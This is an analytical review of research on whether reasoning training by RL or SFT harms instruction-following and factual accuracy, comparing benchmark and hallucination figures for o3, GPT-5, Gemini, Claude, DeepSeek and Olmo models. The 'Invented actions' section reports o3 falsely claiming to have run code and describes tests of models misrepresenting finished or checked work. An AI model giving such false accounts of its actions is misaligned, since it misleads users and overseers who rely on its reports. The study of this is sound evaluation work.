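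A more basic problem with the audit is that some models had more ability to lose than others. All six RL models began as base models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as finished assistants. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval. SimpleRL-7B, an RL model of the same size, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. They ended less than a point apart, but the first counts as a severe loss and the second as a small gain. In the experiment, every copy started from the same base model, which avoids this problem but leaves unmeasured how much a finished assistant would lose.

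### Whether the low scores show lost ability

Ignorance can't explain a score of 2.3 on HaluEval, because guessing would score about 50 if the test asks for a yes-or-no judgement, as its description suggests. A model that solves half the problems in a difficult maths competition should also be able to answer more than 1.7% of questions about a passage it has been given. More likely, the model often wrote something that the marking program couldn't recognise as an answer.

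The MC-TACO scores support the same conclusion. Two of the released SFT models score exactly 33.9, while the copy trained on plain solutions and one other model both score 66.1. These numbers add up to 100, as they would if two of the models answered yes to everything and the other two answered no. So the 66.1 in the table, though it looks like a good score, may not reflect any understanding of time.

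Qwen3-14B, the finished assistant from the same family, can answer with its reasoning on or off. It scores 90.5 on IFEval with reasoning off and 42.9 with reasoning on, almost the same as the copy trained on traces. Its HaluEval score drops from 70.7 to 5.5 when reasoning is on. Both modes use the same model, so the lower IFEval score can't mean that it has lost the ability to follow instructions. If the checker treats the trace as part of the answer, a long trace will break a word limit however good the final answer is.

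Some of the failures would matter to a user. In one example printed by Huan and colleagues, the model has to repeat the request, with nothing before it, and then write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The SFT model starts by discussing the task instead, keeps going over the same points for more than 3,000 tokens and never writes the email. The RL model writes the email, but it repeats a sentence it was supposed to leave out, and the title has no brackets in the printed reply.

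Reasoning traces can't account for all of the loss, since the copy given SFT on plain solutions also did badly on IFEval and HaluEval. It may have learned to treat every request as a maths problem. Similarly, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* that models could no longer understand other kinds of instruction after final-stage training on hundreds of thousands of maths examples.

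None of the twelve tests in Huan and colleagues' experiment measures the quality of prose, so the experiment can't show whether RL on maths makes writing duller. The RL model's email, for example, opens with "I hope this message finds you well", and a better opening would not raise its IFEval score. The experiment does show that a model can learn a lot of maths by RL without losing much of its ability to follow checkable instructions.

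### Why a model's own answers may disturb it less

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on plain solutions. On maths problems, it was 0.084 and 0.372. They also checked how the base model ranked each token the trained models wrote. The average shift in rank was about 1 place for RL and more than 10 for SFT on plain solutions. In the resignation email, SFT on traces had promoted words used for checking a proof, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are not useful in such an email.

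The RL run had no KL penalty, so these figures fit the argument of *RL's Razor* that RL stays close to its starting point even without one. The paper's toy experiment helps show why. A small network is given a picture of a digit and has to name any even digit if the picture shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. Suppose the picture shows a 4, and the network answers "4" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. RL can remove the odd answers while keeping the ratio of "4" to "2", giving 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from the original network is then only 0.22. If the training examples always give "2" as the answer, SFT pushes the network towards saying "2" every time, with a divergence of 1.61. Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but SFT would have changed the original much more than the task required.

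A maths problem likewise has many correct solutions, and those written by another model may be far from the ones a model would write itself. *RL's Razor* proves that in simple cases with right-or-wrong rewards, and under certain conditions, RL ends at the model closest to the starting one among those that always get the answer right.

They also tested language models, starting from an assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on maths, science questions or tool use, with no KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings for each method. RL left the scores on six older tests, including IFEval, nearly unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them, most sharply after maths training. Huan and colleagues had started from a base model, so these results partly fill that gap, though the assistant was much smaller than their model.

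Two features of RL could explain the result: the model learns from its own answers, and it is pushed away from wrong ones. The researchers tested these separately on the science questions. A version of RL that rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones did about as well as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model led to about as much forgetting as SFT. So the source of the answers seems to matter more than the penalty for mistakes.

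The same research suggests that imitation can be safe if the examples are close enough to what the model would write anyway. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as RL, and *Retaining by Doing* also found that such examples reduced forgetting. In the toy experiment, the researchers could calculate the set of perfectly accurate answers closest to the model's own, and SFT on those caused even less forgetting than RL.

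KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's internal activations explained only 52% to 55% in the toy experiment. This casts some doubt on another part of Huan and colleagues' explanation, that RL preserves the model's internal representations. They measured how far the average activations moved along two main directions. On the non-reasoning tests, the shift was nearly the same for RL (36.9) and SFT on traces (38.2), but the models scored 53.2 and 21.1 respectively. SFT on plain solutions shifted the activations about three times as far, but did less harm than SFT on traces.

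### Whether imitation has to cause such losses

How much a model forgets during SFT depends a good deal on how developers do it. One important choice is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Huan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Equal rates wouldn't necessarily be fair, because the two methods produce different kinds of update, but such a high rate could have caused some of the forgetting.

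Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how much training settings can matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools. Compared with the settings that scored best on that task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on a set of older tests. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on exam questions. Well-chosen SFT settings matched GRPO on the exams, with essentially no loss elsewhere.

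Joshi and colleagues conclude that training a model on its own answers is not what prevents forgetting. That seems too strong if it means the source of the answers makes no difference, because they also found that a method using the model's own answers was less sensitive to the settings than SFT. Their main tasks were science questions, tool use and law exams, not long maths traces. But they show that SFT can work without much forgetting, and that researchers who choose settings only for the best score on the new task will tend to miss this.

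The number of examples matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually trains on several answers to each question, while SFT may train on only one. Their own RL runs used eight answers per question, and Huan and colleagues' experiment used sixteen. Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. RL raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per question did worse, but SFT with as many answers as RL had used, about 138,000, did as well or better, even though about 98,000 of those answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still contained useful steps.

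This is a good objection to the claim that only RL generalises, but it doesn't show that SFT preserves instruction-following, because the tests measured reasoning. The best mixture also took 90% of its answers from a model already trained by RL, so a developer using it would still depend on RL. Answer format may also affect these results. After SFT with one Qwen3-14B answer per question, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would score about 10.

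Two released models are more direct evidence that SFT on traces need not ruin instruction-following. LIMO and s1.1 both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scores 79.1 on IFEval in Huan and colleagues' audit. According to Zhou and colleagues, LIMO was trained on 817 examples and s1.1 on 1,000, nearly all of them maths. LIMO still scores 75.9 on IFEval, while s1.1 scores 52.8. LIMO also improved by about a tenth, relative to its starting score, on tests of science and logic. The difference between the two models presumably comes from the examples themselves or the training settings, since both were trained by imitation on a similar number of examples.

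Large losses are still common in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT reduced scores for general abilities by 33.2 points on average, and instruction-following was among the abilities that declined. It also describes MathIF, a test in which a model must solve a maths problem while obeying another instruction, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that solves the problem but doesn't follow the instruction fails, so better reasoning doesn't make up for worse instruction-following.

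The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that poor results outside the training domain may come from bad training conditions, not an inherent limit of SFT. If so, developers could presumably avoid much of the damage by choosing gentler settings and examples closer to the model's own writing.

### Losses under reinforcement learning alone

RL can also harm instruction-following when no imitation stage comes before it. The clearest case in Huan and colleagues' audit is DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Its IFEval score fell from 83.8 to 59.8, and its average on the four non-reasoning tests fell from 54.8 to 40.4. The transferability index is only −6.8 because the relative gain in maths was very large. The base model's IFEval score of 83.8 is oddly higher than the 79.1 of the finished assistant from the same family, so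 the exact size of the fall is doubtful. But a loss of 24 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL leaves other abilities unchanged.

Another RL model in the audit, from the experiment with 232,000 questions, has a printed non-reasoning index of +38.9, but its individual scores give about −6. Its average was almost the same as the base model's (45.9 against 45.7). It improved greatly on HaluEval but got worse on CoQA and MC-TACO. These results support the claim that RL does less damage than SFT, but not the claim that maths RL improves non-reasoning abilities in general.

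RL may also cause more forgetting when a model learns several unfamiliar tasks in turn. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. They report severe forgetting under both RL and SFT. They argue that the usual KL penalty can't prevent this, because it limits changes in the model's behaviour on the current task rather than on the old ones. They therefore expect divergence on the new task, which *RL's Razor* uses to predict forgetting, to work as a predictor only if the old and new tasks are similar enough.

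The most relevant experiment for code used a version of Olmo 3 that its developers trained by RL on programming problems alone, starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested copies of the model from different points in that training. They gave each copy a list of ten names, each paired with a one-word task, followed by some distracting text, then asked which task went with one of the names. Over 2,400 training steps, the share of correct answers fell from 59.0% to 51.0%.

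Finding something in the prompt is useful for almost any work, including programming, so this could be a real side effect of a narrow reward. But the evidence is weak. The result comes from one training run with 300 trials at each point, so the fall is only about two standard errors if the trials are independent. There is no comparison with the same amount of training on other material, and the public release does not include the raw data. Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a separate small classifier for each copy of the model to read the right answer from its internal activations. On the list test, the classifiers' accuracy showed no clear trend, so the model may still have held the information while becoming worse at using it.

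Their results for Olmo 2 show almost the opposite pattern. On a similar test of the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the number of failures from 194 to 58 out of 400, preference training reduced it to 49, and the final RLVR stage to 48. Imitation greatly improved recall from the prompt, and RLVR made almost no difference. But the SFT stage was part of building a general assistant, so it is not a fair comparison with training on maths traces alone.

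## Hallucination rates in released reasoning models

Experiments on open models can isolate the effect of a training stage, but few people use those models to look things up. The best-known evidence that reasoning models invent facts comes from o3, a commercial model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI trained o3 to reason using large-scale reinforcement learning, and found in its own test that the model hallucinated about twice as often as its predecessor, o1.

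### The o3 and o4-mini figures

OpenAI (2025) tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. According to the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release), the hallucination rate was 33% for o3, 48% for o4-mini and 16% for o1. Three months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had reported a rate of 14.8% for o3-mini in that model's system card.

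Both cards also give the share of questions each model answered correctly. For each model, this share and the hallucination rate add up to less than 100%, presumably because the model declined the remaining questions. On that assumption, the results per 100 questions are as follows.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (not a reasoning model) | 28.4 | 52.4 | 19.2 | 65% |
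| o1-mini | 19.6 | 27.4 | 53.0 | 58% |
| o3-mini | 21.7 | 14.8 | 63.5 | 41% |
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 25% |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 57% |

The published rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The rate for o3 is more than twice that for o3-mini, but o3-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than o3.

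OpenAI explains the difference between o3 and o1 similarly. It says that o3 makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong, but that the cause needs more research. The table fits this explanation. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini is weaker. The company says smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. But o3-mini got far fewer questions right than o4-mini and still gave less than a third as many wrong answers, mostly because it attempted so few questions.

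The January figures also make it hard to claim that reasoning training always increases hallucination. GPT-4o-mini has the highest rate in the table, and the two small reasoning models OpenAI compared with it hallucinated much less. A reader of that card alone might well conclude that reasoning training reduces hallucination.

People outside OpenAI can check little of this because, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out when o3 came out, the company had shared no further details of PersonQA. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, o3 was right on 49% and wrong on 51%, while o1 was right on 47% and wrong on 44%. That is seven more wrong answers per 100 questions and only two more right ones. OpenAI calls this effect minor, and the rise in wrong answers is smaller than on PersonQA, but the ratio of added wrong answers to added right ones is worse.

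### How answering more often changes the rate

Tu and colleagues' warning about models that attempt more questions applies here. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 40 correctly, a 50% chance on each of the next 30, and a 10% chance on each of the last 30. If it can tell these groups apart, it can choose how many questions to attempt.

| Questions attempted | Right | Wrong | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempted answer |
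|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best-known 40 | 36 | 4 | 4% | 10% |
| The best-known 70 | 51 | 19 | 19% | 27% |
| All 100 | 54 | 46 | 46% | 46% |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. Measuring errors as a share of attempted answers doesn't remove the effect, because the extra questions it attempts are the ones it is least sure of. So o3 could have a higher hallucination rate than o1 on both measures and still know as much or more. o3 also got more questions right, so the PersonQA result is poor evidence that reasoning training made it forget facts.

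o3's extra errors can still outweigh its extra correct answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, o1 scores 47 − 16 = 31 and o3 scores 59 − 33 = 26. o1 would probably be better for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can might still prefer o3.

The models' tendency to answer may not fully explain their hallucinations, either. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a blog post that accuses OpenAI of making its models overconfident, says that two outside tests also found more hallucination in the new models. One was Google's FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stick to a document supplied to the model. If o3 did worse on that test too, its hallucinations didn't come only from guessing at facts it couldn't recall.

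### Invented actions

PersonQA also doesn't cover false claims a model makes about its own work, like o3's claim to have run code on a laptop. Transluce found that claim in tests before the model's release, and according to TechSpot, o3 also claimed to have copied the results into its answer. Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of Transluce, thought o3's hallucination rate might make it less useful. Kian Katanforoosh, who runs the company Workera and teaches at Stanford, said o3 was excellent for coding but often produced broken web links.

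A model that writes good code but gives broken links is roughly what one would expect if training had rewarded only working code. But a program can easily test whether a link works. If developers simply left out that check, the problem was their choice of rewards, and they could fix it without giving up reinforcement learning. This is speculative, since Katanforoosh's complaint and Transluce's example are both about finished models and don't show how they were trained.

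OpenAI now tests for faults of this kind. One test in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a model a task that would normally need a web search but no working search tool. The model fails if its final message doesn't disclose that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model, failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship since September. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports of finished or checked work, Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as Astra.

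Ratios like these don't reveal how common the fault was, since a tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%. But they show that the fault still existed more than a year after o3, and that OpenAI could reduce it sharply in a model still trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

### GPT-5 and the effect of web search

The first large fall in factual errors came with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 has a fast version, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI compared both with its older models on LongFact, which asks for long answers about concepts or objects, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. The figures below are the percentages of wrong claims, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

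| Model | LongFact concepts, no search | LongFact objects, no search | FActScore, no search | FActScore, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 | – |
| o3 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 | 5.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 | – |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Without search, nearly a quarter of o3's claims on FActScore were wrong, more than four times the rate of GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it answers. This looks more like a real loss of accuracy than the PersonQA result does, although a model that makes more claims per answer will still tend to include some less certain ones. The loss was gone in the next release, gpt-5-thinking, whose error rates were close to GPT-4o's on LongFact and lower on FActScore.

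Search cut o3's hallucination rate on FActScore from 24.2% to 5.7%. The rate for gpt-5-thinking is about six times lower than o3's when both models have search or neither does. Comparing o3 without search to gpt-5-thinking with it gives a 24-fold difference, but that includes the effect of search.

OpenAI also tested the models with search on prompts from real ChatGPT use. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, almost the same as GPT-4o's 12.9%, while gpt-5-thinking's rate was 4.5%. The share of responses with at least one major error fell from 22.0% for o3 to 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. Little of this improvement comes from making fewer claims, because the average number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. These figures imply that o3 made about 1.1 wrong claims per response and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3.

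The improvement among the smaller models came more from declining to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports that o4-mini declined 1% of questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. If the newer model had declined questions at random, its right answers would have roughly halved. Instead, it gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it must have been fairly good at identifying the questions it would have got wrong. Explaining why o4-mini guessed so often requires looking at how developers score answers, in training and in tests.

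Some outside evidence supports an improvement, though it doesn't compare GPT-5 with o3. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that the researcher Akari Asai tested the models' scientific citations. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong, half as many as GPT-4o did.

### OpenAI's models after GPT-5

OpenAI's later figures are hard to compare because the company keeps changing its tests. The earlier figures for GPT-5's reasoning version were 4.5% for wrong claims and 4.8% for responses with at least one major error. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card lists the same version's rates as 1.1% and 7.3%. One rate fell and the other rose, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the marking.

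Comparisons within a single card are safer. According to Aigazine's figures, the rate of wrong claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 1.5% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 more accurate even though Altman said the company had "screwed up" the model's writing.

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, its everyday ChatGPT model, with new versions of GPT-5.6. The company's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports error rates on three sets of difficult prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and medical, legal and financial questions. Another model, with web access, checked the claims. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Those of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

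OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement was largest when the models did little reasoning. But the test used only conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, which can make a newer model look better than it is. For example, two models might each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, but mostly different ones. If both are tested only on the 10 questions the older model got wrong, the newer one will look far better, though the two are equally accurate overall.

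This may matter less for the August comparison, because the set of fact-heavy conversations didn't depend on flagged errors and showed about the same improvement. For both releases, OpenAI describes the prompts and the marking but doesn't say whether the tested models could search the web. It also warns that error rates on such difficult prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

PersonQA has dropped out of the hallucination tests in the Astra card, so there is no direct way to compare Astra with o3's 33%.

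### Independent tests of Gemini and Claude

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It gives each model a score from −100 to 100, in effect the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero at launch. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 because of its accuracy, despite a high hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed the strong results of Anthropic's Claude models to low hallucination rates.

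A year later the highest net score had risen from 13 to 54. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the change of test can't explain the rise.

| Result in November 2026 | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

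The hallucination rate here isn't comparable with OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis leaves out the questions that a model gets right and asks how many of the rest it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

On PersonQA, this formula would give o1 a rate of 30%, o4-mini 75% and o3 80%. o3 would rank below o4-mini, despite having more right answers and fewer wrong ones, because it declined so few of the questions it couldn't answer. A model that can answer very few questions can also get a low rate by declining the rest. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded its lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that answers without reasoning and presumably declined almost every question.

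The leading models' published scores are enough to estimate how often each one answers wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 questions in 100 right and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22 wrong. By the formula above, its hallucination rate is nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must get about 59 right and just under 5 wrong.

The best models of late 2026 still differ, as o1 and o3 did, in how readily they answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions right and 17 more wrong than Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon seems to be even more cautious than Carbon. Its net score is outside the top three, which, with a hallucination rate of 4%, implies an accuracy of about 48% or lower.

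Anthropic's Claude was more cautious than Google's models in 2025, but the two companies have since in effect swapped places. This suggests that a company's general approach to training doesn't determine how readily its models guess. Reasoning doesn't seem to prevent caution, either. In April 2026, before the test was revised, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, for a reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

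### Falling rates under continued reinforcement learning

Error rates fell while OpenAI was still training its models to reason by reinforcement learning. The Astra card describes that part of the training in nearly the same words as the o3 card. Neither card gives the amount of training, so nobody outside the company can plot hallucination rates against it. But gpt-5-thinking had no trouble matching GPT-4o without search, which is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct maths and code inevitably makes models less factual.

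This is a serious problem for the strong reading of the built-in view, but less so for the weaker reading, on which the harm appears only when developers reward nothing else. OpenAI may have added rewards for factual accuracy or for admitting ignorance. It may also have improved the factual knowledge its models gain in pretraining, or trained them on better examples. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research, which leaves all of these possibilities open.

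A defender of the built-in view could also argue that the harm remains but is hidden by other improvements. If so, GPT-5 would have been even more accurate without its maths and code training. Comparing gpt-5-thinking with gpt-5-main doesn't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't published how their training differed.

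## Whether reasoning training makes models less factual

Researchers outside OpenAI can't rerun its training, but they can compare open models. Those who have done so disagree, even when comparing the same two models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The same company built both from the same base model, but R1 is a reasoning model and V3 is a chat model. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, gave both models short questions with one known answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, an early version of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, tested them on popular misconceptions and on telling true answers from invented ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked for long answers and checked each claim against web search results.

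| Test (higher is better) | Tested by | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Yao and colleagues | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yao and colleagues | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Li and Ng | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HaluEval (which of two answers is true) | Li and Ng | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| HalluQA (truthfulness in Chinese) | Li and Ng | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| Long answers, share of claims supported | Chen and colleagues | 55.0 | 44.7 |

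R1 does better than V3 on the two tests of recall and worse on all the others. One possible reason is that a reasoning trace gives the model several chances to recall the single fact a short question needs. A long answer needs dozens of facts, and thinking for longer can't supply the ones the model never learned. R1's long answers contained fewer supported claims than V3's (27.0 on average against 30.7), and a smaller share of their claims was supported, so R1's mistakes didn't come only from saying more. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, did say more than its chat counterpart. It made more supported claims per answer (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision (the share of its claims that the evidence supports) was lower, at 38.3% against 51.4%.

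Li and Ng read through 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't. Most of R1's errors came from a mistaken step in the reasoning. In others, R1 reasoned correctly but gave a different answer, or reached the right answer but kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. These examples show how reasoning can fail, but the sample leaves out questions that R1 answered correctly and V3 didn't, so it can't show how often reasoning helped.

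### Training recipes compared

Yao and colleagues think the results depend on which training stages a model has been through. They compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and grouped the pairs by training recipe. The figures below are changes in the percentage of correct answers.

| Recipe | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning, then RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
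| RL alone | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT alone (distillation) | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

A single harmful stage would not easily explain this. If either SFT or RL did the harm by itself, the first group, which had both, should have lost accuracy too. The two stages may work better together, with SFT teaching the model to write an orderly trace and RL teaching it to use one. Or the groups may differ in some other way. The models in the first group are mostly companies' flagship products, which get a lot of other training, whereas the RL-only models are mostly research experiments.

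The comparisons in the first group are also the weakest. Yao and colleagues couldn't run R1's base model, so they used V3 instead. The Chinese company Zhipu hadn't released the starting point for one of its two GLM models. The Qwen3-32B pair is a single model with its reasoning switched on and off, so it measures the effect of writing a reasoning trace, not of training. In the one remaining pair, GLM-4-Z1-32B scored 0.6 points higher than its base model on SimpleQA and 2.7 points higher on TriviaQA.

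In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the Qwen3 models' answers question by question and found that a small net gain can result from many changes in both directions. On TriviaQA, switching reasoning on changed 10.2% of Qwen3-32B's answers from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 4 points. The reasoning traces for the answers that became wrong often contained phrases like "Hmm, not sure". Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can also give two different answers to the same question in the same mode.

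A bigger problem is that Yao and colleagues counted only right answers, so a model that said "I don't know" scored no better than one that made something up. By that measure, o3 would count as more factual than o1 because it got more PersonQA questions right, even though it also gave twice as many wrong answers. So the models with both stages may well have scored higher because they recalled more facts, without making things up any less often.

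Some of the losses aren't inventions either, because a model that never finishes its answer hasn't told the user anything false. One RL-only model, DeepMath-Zero, fell from 54.5% to 34.4% on TriviaQA. Of its wrong answers, 14.7% contained what Yao and colleagues call flaw repetition, where the model repeats the same faulty thought, sometimes until it runs out of space. That is nearly 10 of every 100 questions asked, so looping could account for up to half of the fall. In another 4.3% of wrong answers, the final answer didn't match the reasoning, which a user would also find annoying.

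Yao and colleagues also tested calibration by asking each question ten times and measuring the gap between how often the model repeated an answer and how often that answer was right. The average gap rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B. The paper claims that the RL-only and SFT-only models lost information about their own uncertainty, because a small classifier could no longer use a model's internal activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The scores reported for this classifier can't be right. It scored 15.5% on one model, when random yes-or-no guesses would score 50%. Nine of the ten scores are also identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

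Their measurement of how far training moved the parameters of four models is more helpful. DeepMath-Zero's parameters moved far less than the others', yet it lost 20 points on TriviaQA. GLM-4-Z1-32B's moved the most, and it improved. So these models didn't lose facts simply because training overwrote a large part of the network.

### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng blame RL that rewards only the final answer. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because four of their six pairs compare a chat model with a distilled one that had no RL of its own. Three of those four distilled models appear in their results table, scoring between 11.6% and 24.8% on HaluEval. That is far below chance, so the marking program probably couldn't read many of the answers, as happened in Huan and colleagues' tests. Another pair in the table shows the opposite result, with OpenAI's o1 beating GPT-4o on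 all three tests, including by 70.2% to 62.6% on HaluEval.

They also explain mathematically how the training could produce hallucinations. The explanation has three parts, all of which assume that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

The first is that learning becomes erratic when right answers are rare. In the simplest form of RL, a wrong answer leaves the model unchanged and a right one produces an update of fixed size. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the average update is p times that size, and the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of that size. The standard deviation is therefore about ten times the average when p is 1%, but equal to it when p is 50%. Li and Ng describe the variance for small p as extremely high, but it is high only relative to the average, since p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. The practical point still holds, because the model learns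 from a few lucky successes, including any false statements in their reasoning.

The second cause Li and Ng propose is randomness, or entropy. Entropy is zero when a model always gives the same answer to a question, and it rises as the model spreads its probability over more answers. Li and Ng argue that training must keep entropy above some minimum, because a model that rarely succeeds has to keep trying different answers to find the right one. They also argue that a model choosing among many uncertain answers will more often produce a false one. But they assume this minimum, and the reward doesn't require it. Once the model has found the right answer, it gets the most reward by giving that answer every time.

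The third cause is that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it never tries the right one, and every attempt earns 0, so training provides no signal that another answer would do better. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, though they acknowledge that it is strictly a minimum, because even a slight shift towards the right answer would raise the expected reward. GRPO has the same problem with groups in which every answer is wrong.

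These are real features of learning from right-or-wrong rewards, but it is less clear that they explain why maths training would damage a model's knowledge of, say, film directors. All three concern questions the model is trained on, and maths training doesn't include questions about directors. The third explains why RL might not correct an existing false belief, but not why the model would have more false beliefs afterwards. The mathematics would explain the measured losses only if a habit of inventing steps in maths carries over to other subjects, which is possible but which Li and Ng haven't shown.

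### Olmo 3 before and after RLVR

Olmo 3 Instruct is a better test because its developers released a copy of the model saved after each training stage. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, asked the 7-billion-parameter version for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 other people, places and things, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. They checked each claim against Wikipedia or Google results.

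| | After SFT | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: claims supported | 30.7% | 45.7% | 51.8% |
| Biographies: number of supported claims | 4,638 | 5,230 | 4,860 |
| Biographies: refusals | 9 | 200 | 229 |
| Descriptions: claims supported | 77.9% | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| Descriptions: number of supported claims | 6,939 | 7,566 | 7,235 |
| Descriptions: refusals | 7 | 25 | 29 |

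RLVR raised precision on both tests. It also made the model refuse slightly more often and make fewer true claims, 7% fewer for biographies. But false claims in the biographies fell much more, from roughly 6,200 to 4,500. In the biographies it did write, the model made on average about as many true claims as before (around 18) and four fewer false ones. Part of this improvement must come from refusing to write about the most obscure people, though 29 extra refusals out of 500 probably can't explain all of it.

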